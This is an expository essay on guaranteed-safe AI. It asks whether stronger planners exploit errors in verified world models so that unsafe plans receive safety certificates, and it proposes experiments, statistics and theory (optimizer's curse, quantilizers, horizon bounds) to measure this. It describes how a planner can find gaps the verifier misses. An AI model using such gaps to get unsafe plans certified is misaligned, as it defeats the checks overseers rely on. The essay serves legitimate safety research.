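# Experiments to test whether stronger planners break verified world models

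## The dispute over planners and verified world models

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling AI systems by mathematical proof. An AI system may suggest a plan, but nobody carries it out until a separate program has proved that it is acceptably safe, given a mathematical description of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper that reports no experiments, named and defined the family. The paper argues that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss an input that causes harm.

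The dispute is about the world model that the safety proofs rely on. The model will contain mistakes, and a system that is very good at finding plans may also be very good at finding the unsafe plans that those mistakes let through. Critics conclude that the proofs will stop protecting people just as AI systems become strong enough to make them necessary. Proponents reply that an incomplete model can still be safe to rely on if it errs on the side of caution, and that a stronger planner would then have no advantage in getting unsafe plans approved.

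### World model, specification and verifier

A hypothetical warehouse robot has to carry a pallet across a floor where people are working (the numbers here are illustrative). A *world model* is a mathematical description of how actions change the world. Here it contains a map of the shelves, the robot's speed and braking distance, and a rule that a person can walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second. A *safety specification* is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Here it requires that the robot never touch a person or, in a weaker form, that the chance of contact stay below one in a million per trip.

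The *verifier* is a program that checks whether a plan meets the specification in the world model. It draws a circle around each person, with a radius that grows by 1.5 metres every second, and accepts a route only if the robot stays outside every circle. The *planner* proposes the routes. It can be a textbook search algorithm or a large neural network, and nobody has to understand how it works.

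When the verifier accepts a route, it issues a *certificate*: a checkable proof that the plan meets the specification in the world model, or a proven upper bound on the probability that it does not. Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal version. Their world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

which takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range.

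This definition doesn't mention the real warehouse. If somebody runs across the aisle at four metres per second, the robot may hit them on a certified route even though the proof contains no mistake.

### Why critics expect certificates to fail

Critics argue that every model of a real setting has errors, and that some of those errors make a harmful plan look both safe and useful. In their view, stronger search finds more of these plans, so certificates fail most often with the strongest planners, which are the ones people wanted certificates for.

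Andrew Dickson uses cases from engineering and biology to argue that every model has errors, which is the easiest premise to defend. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally checked part of the onboard computing for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out bugs in the design they checked, but it did not cover the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in a Mars mission, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave most of the risk in place. The gap between what has been modeled and what a proof of safety would need to cover is wider in biology. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated twenty minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, which has about two billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and Dickson thinks that proving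 a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating whole bodies for years.

The biological case relies on a higher standard than the proponents propose. Dalrymple and colleagues want a conservative bound on the risk from a sequence, and a synthesis machine that makes only sequences from an approved list needs no model of the body, though somebody still has to draw up the list. The rover case is harder to answer, because the engineers had every reason to want a proof about the landing itself but settled for a proof about the computing.

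Zac Hatfield-Dodds turned down an offer to co-author with Dalrymple and colleagues, although he supports the research as one part of a wider portfolio. He objects that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine, which makes both the model and the specification very hard to write. He asks what a model or specification for a biology laboratory would look like if it had to block dangerous outcomes without blocking legitimate research. He has also bet that nobody will produce a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked.

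Errors that make a dangerous route look safe are more serious than errors that make a safe route look dangerous, which only slow the warehouse down. Suppose the model gives the robot the same braking distance everywhere, but the floor near the loading dock is wet and the robot slides three times as far there. The verifier can then certify a full-speed route across the wet patch, and the route looks attractive because it is fast. *Model exploitation* means preferring a plan because an error in the model makes the plan look better than it is. It can be harder to see in software. For example, a program might send a database server a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an undiscovered bug. To reject that program, the verifier would need a model of the server that includes the bug.

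A weak planner that compares ten routes will probably keep to the main aisles, but a stronger one that compares ten million will find the shortcut over the wet floor and choose it if no other route scores better. It can do this without intending to hurt anyone. Critics make a related point about a hostile bridge designer. Engineers who follow today's design rules build sound bridges when they want them to stand, but someone who wanted a collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule and still falls down.

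Dalrymple and colleagues accept something close to this for specifications. A measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop tracking it once a system optimises against the measure (Goodhart's law), so a strong planner may need a highly accurate specification. The critics apply the same reasoning to the world model. This is plausible, but it is the part of their case that most needs evidence, because better search also finds more good plans that really are safe. If some dry route is faster than the wet one, a stronger planner will move away from the error.

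Wei Dai, who once worked with security proofs in cryptography, cites that field as a historical parallel. He says people often discover that a scheme's security proof is wrong, or that the formal definition of "secure" left something out, even though cryptographers have spent decades working on how to write such proofs. He expects proofs about advanced AI to be even more error-prone. He acknowledges that his experience is more than a decade old.

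Dai's comparison is good evidence that experts can prove the wrong thing, but weaker evidence about planners and world models. A mistaken proof is a different fault from a mistaken model, and a small, reliable proof checker can catch a mistaken proof. The comparison is also a practitioner's judgement, not based on a count of failures, so it cannot show whether failures become more frequent as attackers become more skilled.

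### The proponents' answer: enclose, don't predict

Proponents agree that models are wrong in places, but they deny that a model has to be exact for a proof about it to be worth having. Under the definition of guaranteed-safe AI, the model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them conservatively. This is why the function m returns a set of distributions rather than a single one.

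The growing circles in the warehouse work this way. They cover every place a person could reach, without predicting where the person will walk. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in general the same way, by defining a set of things people might do and requiring the verifier to confirm that the specification holds for each of them.

Steve Omohundro, one of their co-authors, describes the method in terms of enclosures. An enclosure is a range that is certain to contain the true value of some quantity, and the proof shows that the range never overlaps the unsafe region. This doesn't require simulating the system in detail. His example is a weight on a spring. Without friction, its total energy E stays constant, and the energy stored in the spring, ½kx², can never exceed E. So the displacement x never exceeds √(2E/k), and we can calculate this bound without knowing where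 the weight is at any moment.

All of this depends on *containment*, the condition that the world always behaves in a way the model allows. If containment holds, a proof that covers every behaviour the model allows also covers what actually happens, however strong the planner is.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, put the claim in its boldest form: "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible." They add that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. One checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python. People could therefore demand a proof with every plan from an AI system they do not trust, and check it themselves. This is a strong answer to the worry that a clever system might fake a proof. It does not solve the problem of the wet floor, because the proof rules out an event in the model, and the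 result applies to the warehouse only if containment holds.

Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, and about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand.

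The formula is sound, but ε has to hold for the plans the planner picks. An engineer who measures ε on ordinary routes and finds the braking model wrong once in a million steps has learned little about how often the model will be wrong for a planner whose search leads it to the wet patch.

They also argue that an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only in a world that somebody can model accurately. That seems right, but the verifier may not be the one with the accurate model. Critics fear exactly this case, in which the planner understands the warehouse better than the verifier does. The proponents' remaining reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and with a world model they are at least written down where others can challenge them.

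### What caution costs

A model can always achieve containment by allowing almost anything, but the verifier then rejects nearly every plan. In the warehouse, each circle has a radius of 15 metres after ten seconds, so a few people are enough to block every aisle and keep the robot in its bay.

Omohundro gives a small arithmetical example of the same problem. If x can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two x's as unrelated and returns the range from −1 to 1. Critics say that these overestimates accumulate across a large neural network until the bounds are useless. Omohundro answers that better methods track how quantities depend on one another, or split the range into smaller pieces. He adds that nobody needs to verify the network itself, because it can write a simple program or control rule and prove that the program or rule is safe.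 His critics doubt that a system restricted in this way could compete with an unrestricted one.

It also helps to approve an AI system's output for only a limited time and then verify again, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose. If the warehouse certifies only two seconds of movement at a time, the circles reach 3 metres and the aisles become usable, provided the robot can always come to a safe stop if the next certificate doesn't arrive. Dalrymple and colleagues would also add a *runtime monitor*, which compares observations with the model during execution and stops the plan when the two disagree, and a trustworthy backup controller for machines that cannot safely just switch off. It is unknown how much useful work a system could still do with these safeguards. This matters because a model that is safe only because it blocks every plan would not settle the dispute.

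### Omohundro's concession

Omohundro concedes to the critics that an adversary may be able to act on a deeper level of physics than the model describes, and so break the model's assumptions. Mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, for example, but those models assume sound steel, and someone who can tamper with the beams' manufacture can make the models false. This kind of attack has already happened with computer memory. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until bits flip in neighbouring cells, which is impossible in a model of the chip as pure logic.

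Omohundro's remedy is to include such weaknesses in the model as well. His stated goal is correspondingly limited. He wants systems that adversaries "in a specified class" provably cannot break, so the guarantee does not cover adversaries outside that class.

The concession makes containment depend on the planner. People may stay under the limit of 1.5 metres per second while going about their work but exceed it when a loaded robot comes straight at them. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that human drivers may similarly become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, though their warning is about test mileage rather than models. A planner with a wider range of plans has more ways to push the world outside what the model allows. Both sides can therefore accept that a certificate is safe under containment, but they disagree about whether containment still holds when the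 planner is strong enough to look for the exceptions.

### What an experiment can and cannot decide

Part of this dispute can be tested. Researchers can fix a world model, a specification and a verifier, and choose a *reference environment*, a simulator or physical system that stands in for the real world and is used to judge whether a plan was safe. They can then submit plans from weak and strong planners, count the certified plans that break the specification in the reference environment, and plot these failures against planner strength. Repeating the test with more cautious world models would show whether caution flattens the curve and how many useful plans it rules out. Nobody appears to have run this test on a formally certified world model, so the evidence comes from neighbouring fields.

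None of these tests can show whether anyone could write an adequate model of a biology laboratory or an economy, let alone the whole world. A simulator contains only the physics its programmers gave it, so a planner that never escapes the model in simulation might still do so in a real building. Physical tests avoid that problem but cover only the buildings and planners tested.

Failures would not settle the general question either, because proponents can always reply that the tested model was not cautious enough. A failure would count against them only if they had said beforehand which models they consider cautious enough, and for which class of planners.

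## How to count unsafe plans that pass the check

Experimenters need to define what counts as a failure before the first trial. The verifier either certifies or refuses each plan, and the plan is either safe or unsafe in the reference environment, so there are four possible results.

| | Safe in the reference environment | Unsafe in the reference environment |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | Correct approval | **Undetected unsafe plan** |
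| Refused | False alarm | Correct refusal |

The two sides disagree about how fast the count in the bold cell rises as planners get stronger. An *undetected unsafe plan* receives a certificate, breaks the safety specification in the reference environment, and gets past every other check. If a runtime monitor halts the warehouse robot half a metre from a worker, nobody gets hurt, but the certificate was still wrong, so the experimenter should record that plan on a separate line.

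*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety of learned world models, recommends much the same comparison. Researchers would run one set of candidate plans, from the same starting state, in the model and in an independent simulator or test site, then report the plans that the model wrongly passes as safe separately from those it wrongly marks as unsafe. The simulator has to be independent because otherwise it may share omissions with the system under test. If the warehouse simulator also used one braking distance for the whole floor, every route over the wet patch would land in the top left cell and researchers would record a success.

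To fill in the bottom row, experimenters have to execute plans that the verifier rejected. This is easy in a simulator but reckless with a real robot near people. They don't have to execute every rejected plan, because a random sample is enough.

### When a certificate allows some risk

If a certificate rules out accidents, a single accident shows that something was wrong, but a certificate that only limits their probability is harder to refute. Suppose a certificate limits the chance of a collision to 0.1 per cent each time a robot drives a route, and the robot drives it 1,000 times. If the true chance is exactly 0.1 per cent, there is a 63 per cent probability of at least one collision, so one collision does not refute the certificate.

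A plan counts as unsafe when its true failure probability exceeds the certified bound. The true failure probability is the share of runs that would break the specification if the plan were run repeatedly in the reference environment, with all chance events redrawn each time. If the certified bound is 0.1 per cent, four or more collisions in 1,000 runs would be fairly good evidence against the certificate, since a plan that fails at exactly that rate produces that many less than 2 per cent of the time. But an experimenter who tests 1,000 plans with that failure rate should still expect about 19 of them to reach four collisions by luck. To correct for this, the experimenter can rerun the suspicious plans and judge them only on the new runs.

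The experiment should measure the share of certified plans whose certificates are false. Running every certified plan once and comparing the overall accident rate with 0.1 per cent takes less effort, but the average can hide a false certificate. Suppose 999 of 1,000 certified routes are perfectly safe and one ends in a collision half the time. The average risk is 0.05 per cent, which is within the bound, but the risk on the unsafe route is 500 times the certified limit. A planner that finds this route and takes it every day will have a collision about every other day.

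### Three faults behind the same accident

When a certified plan hurts someone, the world model may have been wrong, as with the wet floor. The specification may instead have omitted the harm, for example by banning the robot from touching a person but not from dropping a pallet on one. Or the verifier may have had a bug and checked only the first ten seconds of the route.

Omissions in specifications are easy to make and hard to notice. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well language models translate programming problems into formal specifications, includes a problem in which paired numbers must have no common factor greater than 1. One model's specification only checked that the two numbers were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports non-trivial specification bugs in code that had passed verification. In one case, a fault in a simplified stand-in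 for another part of the program hid an error in the specification.

Verifiers can also fail silently. *SafeDSE* (2026), which describes a tool for designing safety architectures, reports that a broken installation made the solver crash on every problem. The output was "no solution", the same as for a problem that has none. Many verifiers search for a way the plan could go wrong and certify the plan if they find none. In such a verifier, the same crash could cause every plan to be certified.

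A verifier can give a wrong answer even without a bug. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, and those at level 6 converge on the right probability only if they run forever. If such a verifier is stopped after an hour, it may report a probability that is too low, even if the world model is perfect. A test of world models should use a verifier at level 9 or above, which gives a bound that is sound relative to the model.

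*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes the soundness of a verifier from the fidelity of the formal statement it checks. A sound verifier approves only what satisfies the formal statement, but that statement may omit something people require. A route on which the pallet falls on someone does not break a specification that omits pallets, so it does not belong in the bold cell. The experimenter needs to count such cases separately, using a longer list of harms written before the test.

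### Finding out which part failed

To find the fault, the experimenter can first replay the certified actions exactly, then correct one part at a time and submit the same plan again. The replay checks for execution errors, which Wang and colleagues list as a separate source of accidents. For example, if the brakes received their command late, the robot did not carry out the plan that the verifier approved.

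To find the cause of the collision on the wet floor, the experimenter first has an independently written verifier check the plan against the same model and specification. If it rejects the plan, the original verifier made an error. If it accepts the plan, the experimenter corrects the model's braking distance near the loading dock and changes nothing else. If the plan now fails the check, that indicates an error in the model. If it still passes, the experimenter restores the old model and adds the missing harm to the specification.

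Sometimes the verifier will reject an unsafe plan only after more than one part is corrected. For example, the specification may not cover falling pallets, and the model may not describe how a load tips over. Three parts, each either original or corrected, give only eight combinations, so all of them can be tested. If either of two corrections would have stopped the plan on its own, the cause should be recorded as "either", and this rule should be set before the test.

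A correction can also appear to work because it makes the verifier refuse everything. Submitting a plan known to be safe along with the unsafe one guards against this. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix real software faults with machine-checked proofs, uses a similar pair of controls on specifications. Judges check that a correct program passes and that the old faulty program fails. One specification met both conditions but was still inadequate, because it treated every fallback message as the same result and would have let a program return the wrong one. The judges caught this by comparing the specification with the bug report. No run of the verifier would have revealed the problem, just as none would reveal a harm that a safety specification omits.

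Attribution is much easier when the experimenter has planted the error in the model. Whether or not the error was planted, the main result should be the number of undetected unsafe plans caused by model errors, because critics expect that number to grow as planners get stronger. Verifier faults and omitted harms also matter to anyone who wants to use such a system, but if they were included in the total, they could make it rise and lead experimenters to blame the model wrongly.

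### Per plan, per task or per attempt

A count of unsafe plans needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator can reverse the result. In the illustrative figures below, two planners each face 1,000 warehouse tasks. Planner A submits one plan per task. Planner B revises and resubmits each refused plan until it gets a certificate or runs out of attempts. Each planner carries out at most one certified plan per task.

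| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Plans submitted | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Plans certified | 200 | 900 |
| Undetected unsafe plans | 4 | 9 |
| Unsafe per certified plan | 2% | 1% |
| Unsafe per task | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Unsafe per attempt | 0.4% | 0.09% |

Planner B gets half as many unsafe plans past the check as Planner A per certified plan and less than a quarter as many per attempt, but more than twice as many per task. The rate per certified plan should be the main measure because it shows how far people can trust a certificate, which is what the dispute is about. The rate per task shows how much harm the warehouse should expect from a day's work. The rate per attempt is the easiest to distort, because a planner can lower it by submitting thousands of plans that the verifier is sure to reject.

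The same problem arises with classifiers that may decline to answer. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) distinguish the share of accepted predictions that are wrong from the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong. They argue that the first measure suits a user who already has an accepted prediction, and that the second is better for comparing whole systems. A summary score based on the second measure substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of the six data sets they tried.

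Planner A's 200 certified plans are also probably for the easiest tasks, while B's 900 include plans for hard tasks where A got no certificate. Comparing the planners only on tasks where both got a certificate removes that difference but shrinks the sample.

A strong planner that finds one gap in the model may use it in 500 tasks, producing 500 unsafe plans that all rest on one error. The experimenter should therefore report the number of distinct errors next to the number of unsafe plans. The 500 plans are also not independent, so the usual statistical formulas would make the result look far more certain than it is.

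### Why a low count can be worthless

If the verifier rejects every plan, the rate of unsafe plans per task is zero and the rate per certified plan is undefined. Tan makes this point about acceptance tests in general and asks for both a maximum error rate among accepted cases and a minimum share of cases accepted.

*Coverage* is the share of cases a system accepts. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how a system can lower its error rate by accepting fewer cases, and plots error against coverage to show the trade-off. For a planner, coverage is the share of tasks for which it obtains a certified plan that completes the task. Plans that don't complete the task must be excluded because almost any verifier will certify a plan such as "stay in the bay". If a more cautious model cuts unsafe plans from 1 per cent to zero while coverage falls from 80 per cent to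 2 per cent, proponents of verified world models have shown very little.

A cautious checker can raise many false alarms. *Klever* (2023), a framework for verifying C programs, raised 280 memory-safety alarms in version 5.5 of the Linux kernel, and 246 of them (88 per cent) were false. For a later version, 91 per cent were false. Some false alarms came from inaccurate models of the code's environment, and others from imprecise analysis by the verifier. These percentages don't carry over to a warehouse, because alarms about code are not refused plans, but a high refusal rate is still poor evidence that the planner proposed anything dangerous.

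### How many certified plans a test needs

Even if N certified plans all turn out to be safe, some small share p of certified plans may still be unsafe. The chance of seeing no unsafe plans in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/N at 95 per cent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. By Tan's exact calculation, it takes 299 trials without a failure to support a limit of 1 per cent and 2,995 to support 0.1 per cent.

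As an example of testing in general, Dalrymple and colleagues write that a million miles of driving without intervention would show that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The rule gives a higher limit of three in a million miles at 95 per cent confidence.

These limits also apply only to the planner that produced the plans. Tan's statistical guarantees hold for a fixed version of the AI system and a fixed population of tasks, and a material change in either means testing again from the start. If a weak planner produces 3,000 plans with no failures, that result puts no upper limit on a strong planner's failure rate, because the strong planner may choose quite different plans.

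Researchers also cannot compare two planners by their upper limits. If the weak planner has no failures in 300 plans and the strong one has none in 3,000, the limits are 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, but they differ only because the strong planner had more trials. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule in comparisons can produce incoherent assessments, partly because its pessimism compounds when people combine several limits.

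A comparison needs enough plans in each condition to detect a difference that matters. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the weak planner's certified plans are unsafe and 1 per cent of the strong planner's are. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (its *power*), the standard formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

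which gives a little over 1,050 certified plans per condition. At that size the experimenter expects about one unsafe plan from the weak planner and ten or eleven from the strong one. The formula is rough for such small counts, and the common correction raises the figure to about 1,270.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more certified plans. Telling 0.1 per cent from 0.2 per cent takes about 23,500 per condition. The formula gives the number of certified plans, not tasks, so low coverage increases the number of tasks needed. If only a fifth of tasks yield a certificate, 1,050 certified plans require 5,250 tasks. A small study that finds no effect of planner strength may have had too few certified plans to detect one.

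### Measuring the risk of each plan

These figures hold only if the experimenter can tell whether each certified plan is unsafe. When the certificate allows a 0.1 per cent risk, confirming that a single plan is within the bound takes at least 3,000 clean runs, so 1,050 plans need more than three million runs in each condition. Plans with a risk close to the bound need even more runs. Suppose a route crosses the wet patch three times, with a 0.04 per cent chance of a collision at each crossing. Its total risk is just under 0.12 per cent, but showing that this exceeds the bound would take about 165,000 runs with 80 per cent power.

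The experimenter can avoid running each plan thousands of times by using a reference environment in which the probabilities can be computed exactly. The warehouse could be a grid with a finite number of states and known odds of moving from each state to the next. For any fixed plan, a computer starts with the initial state and works out the probability of every state after each step, adding up the probability of a collision along the way. With 1,000 states and 50 steps, this takes at most 50 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in about a second. The route with three crossings then counts as unsafe, and a route with two crossings, at 0.08 per cent, counts as safe. The experimenter still needs around 1,050 certified plans, because the planner's choices across tasks remain a sample, but each plan needs only one calculation. The disadvantage is that a world small enough to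 compute exactly has fewer surprises for a strong planner to find.

Larger simulators require sampling. One way to reduce the number of samples needed is *importance sampling*, which makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. If a person steps out from behind a shelf once in 10,000 trips, the simulator can make it happen once in ten and give each resulting collision a weight of one thousandth. In a long plan, it is hard to know which events to make more common and when. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) adjusts the odds according to the current state of the system. On four test systems, this method gave more accurate estimates than plain random sampling or other importance-sampling methods.

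*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains the method step by step. For example, a robot might come within four metres of a person in one run out of ten. The simulator restarts from those runs, and a tenth of them come within two metres, a tenth of those within one metre, and a tenth of those end in contact. Multiplying the four fractions gives a risk of one in 10,000. In the ideal case, estimating that risk to within about 10 per cent takes roughly 14,400 partial runs, while plain sampling takes a million full runs. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) applied splitting to self-driving cars. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), a version of the method did better than both plain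 sampling and importance sampling on several traffic rules.

The same paper warns that importance samplers which learn their own sampling probabilities can have unbounded error. An estimator that misses a whole type of accident will underestimate the risk and make the certificates look better than they are. Splitting needs near misses to restart from, but a series of database requests that triggers a hidden bug can look harmless until the last request and provide none. Before relying on either method, an experimenter can test it in a small environment where the exact answer is known.

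## How to vary planner strength, and what theory predicts

*Planner strength* means how well a planner finds plans that score highly in the certified model. Experimenters can raise it by letting the planner compare more candidate plans, look further ahead, or choose from a wider range of plans, or by using a more competent planner. Theory predicts a different effect for each of these changes, so an experiment should make only one at a time. If a planner compares more plans and also looks twice as far ahead, nobody can tell which change caused any extra failures.

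### Comparing more candidates

Suppose a program generates warehouse routes at random and the verifier certifies some of them. The planner compares n certified routes and carries out the one with the best score, meaning the one the model predicts will be fastest. Let q be the share of certified routes that are unsafe in the reference environment.

A single candidate is safe with probability 1 − q. If the candidates are independent, all n of them are safe with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The planner can pick an unsafe route only if there is one among the candidates, so

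P(chosen route is unsafe) ≤ 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

How close the failure rate comes to this bound depends on how unsafe routes score. If unsafe routes always outscore safe ones, the planner chooses an unsafe route whenever one is among the candidates, so the failure rate equals the bound. If safe and unsafe routes have the same distribution of scores, a route's safety doesn't affect its chance of being chosen, and the failure rate stays at q however many routes the planner compares.

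Real cases probably fall between these extremes. In the third column of the table, both kinds of route have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, but unsafe routes score one standard deviation better on average. The figures are all illustrative and use q = 0.0001.

| Certified routes compared | Unsafe routes score no better | Unsafe routes score one standard deviation better | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
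| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.17% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 63% |

With 10,000 candidates, the highest failure rate is more than 6,000 times the lowest, although the verifier is wrong about random routes equally often in every column. Measuring q on random plans therefore cannot settle the dispute by itself. The experimenter also has to find out whether unsafe plans score well. If they score one standard deviation worse than safe plans, as when a dry route is faster than the wet one, comparing 100 candidates cuts the failure rate to about a twentieth of q.

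Unsafe routes may also be concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose 99 tasks in 100 have no unsafe certified routes, and in the remaining task 1 per cent of the certified routes are unsafe. The average q is still 0.0001, but the failure rate cannot exceed 1 per cent, because only one task in 100 has any unsafe certified routes. The curve would climb as n grows and then level off. An experimenter who tested only strong planners would see the flat part and might wrongly conclude that strength makes no difference.

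To save work, the experimenter can generate 10,000 certified routes once per task, then find the winner among the first 1, the first 100, and so on. The weak and strong planners then share candidates, which removes some of the luck from the comparison.

The bound applies only to independent candidates. A planner that keeps improving its best route soon proposes routes that the random generator would almost never produce, and the share of unsafe routes among them may be far above q. The experiment therefore needs a separate condition for this kind of search.

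### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have studied a similar effect in ordinary business choices. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by that much on average. With ten options, the average shortfall is 1.54.

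Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that if estimates are unbiased, the average overestimate for the option with the highest estimate cannot be negative. That option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The truly best option's overestimate averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and which option is truly best doesn't depend on them.

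The curse is weaker when the options differ a lot in true value, because estimation errors then rarely change which option is chosen. Smith and Winkler corrected their figures for this effect in 2007 after finding a mistake in their simulation, but the pattern held. The curse is also weaker when the estimates share the same error. In another of their examples, two options have equal value and each estimate is either too high or too low by a fixed amount. The chosen option looks better than it is 75 per cent of the time if the errors are independent, and 50 per cent of the time if they are always the same.

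This suggests that the failure rate should rise with planner strength when the model's errors are confined to a few places. For example, a model that is wrong only about the floor near the loading dock steers the planner there. An error shared by all routes, such as underestimating every travel time by ten seconds, doesn't change how the planner ranks them, but it may cause false certificates at every planner strength.

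A route that takes 40 seconds when the model predicted 30 is disappointing, but not in itself a safety problem. The curse matters for certificates when one error both improves the score and hides the danger, as on the wet floor, or when the planner can keep submitting plans until the model underestimates the risk of one. For example, suppose the limit on collision risk is 0.1 per cent, ten routes each have a true risk of 0.12 per cent, and model errors scatter the calculated risks around that true value with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. A single route then has about a 16 per cent chance of getting a false certificate. If the errors are independent, a planner that submits all ten has an 82 per cent chance of getting at least one.

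To correct the error, Smith and Winkler propose averaging each estimate with a prior estimate of what such options are usually worth. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the required probabilities should come from. Even with good probabilities, averaging removes the error only on average. It does not limit the risk of any particular plan, so it cannot replace a certificate.

### Limiting the search

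Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, a planner that limits its own search. It starts with a distribution of ordinary plans, such as the routes human drivers take, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction. If that fraction is the top 10 per cent, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was among the ordinary plans. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the ordinary plans, or 100 times for the top 1 per cent, according to MIRI's summary of her work, *New paper* (2015). *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

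Picking the best of n candidates has a similar limit, since it makes any plan at most n times as likely. If q is 0.0001, both the best of 100 and a random pick from the top 1 per cent have a failure rate of at most about 1 per cent. A quantilizer is useful to an experimenter because the chosen fraction sets its strength directly, and more computing power doesn't raise its limit.

The limit protects less when the ordinary plans are unsafe. If human drivers often cross the wet patch, a quantilizer based on their routes will cross it too. Taylor also showed that quantilizers work badly for repeated choices. If a robot picks separately from the top tenth of its options at each of five junctions, some combination of turns can become 100,000 times as likely as before. That removes all protection when one route in 10,000 is unsafe. The experimenter should therefore apply the limit to whole routes.

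*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers limited optimisation as a safety measure but expects it to reduce performance too much. Lower performance matters less in an experiment, where the weak planners don't need to do useful work.

### Looking further ahead

Small errors add up more over a longer planning horizon. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calculates how far ahead a planner can look before those errors can reverse its choices by more than a set amount. The result applies to problems with a finite number of states and actions and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.

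The planner discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, which gives it an effective horizon of h = 1/(1 − γ) steps. This is 10 steps if γ is 0.9 and 100 steps if γ is 0.99. The model error δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world assign to any event in the next step, over all states and actions. The tolerance ε is an amount of reward. The model is *ε-exploitable* if one policy beats another by more than ε in the model but loses to it by more than ε in the world. The paper proves that this cannot happen if h is no greater than the *safe horizon*

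H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a tolerance of 0.1 and a model error of 0.001, the safe horizon is about 10.6 steps. Reducing the error to 0.0001 raises it to about 32 steps. A model that is ten times as accurate therefore lets the planner look only about three times as far ahead. The paper also gives a simpler and slightly stricter rule, √(ε/δ). Under that rule, a horizon of 1,000 steps would need a model error of one in ten million.

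The proof uses an earlier result that a policy's total reward in the model and in the world can differ by at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

If one policy beats another by more than ε in the model but loses to it by more than ε in the world, the gap between them differs by more than 2ε between model and world. Each policy's value can differ by at most B, so B must be greater than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the formula. For small errors, B is roughly δh², because a longer plan has more steps at which an error can occur and more reward to lose when one does.

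No better formula is possible without further assumptions. The paper's proof uses a system that earns one point per step until it permanently stops working. In the model, one action is harmless and the other stops the system with probability δ. In the world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. Most errors do less damage than this worst case. In two of the paper's small examples, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35 points, when the theorem allowed 8.79 and 8.52.

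The theorem is about rewards, but a similar argument works for accidents. If the world departs from the model with probability at most δ at each step, a plan's true risk over n steps is at most its certified risk plus nδ. With ten steps and δ = 0.001, a plan certified at 0.1 per cent has a true risk of at most 1.1 per cent. This bound holds for every planner because δ is the worst error anywhere, not a rate measured on ordinary routes.

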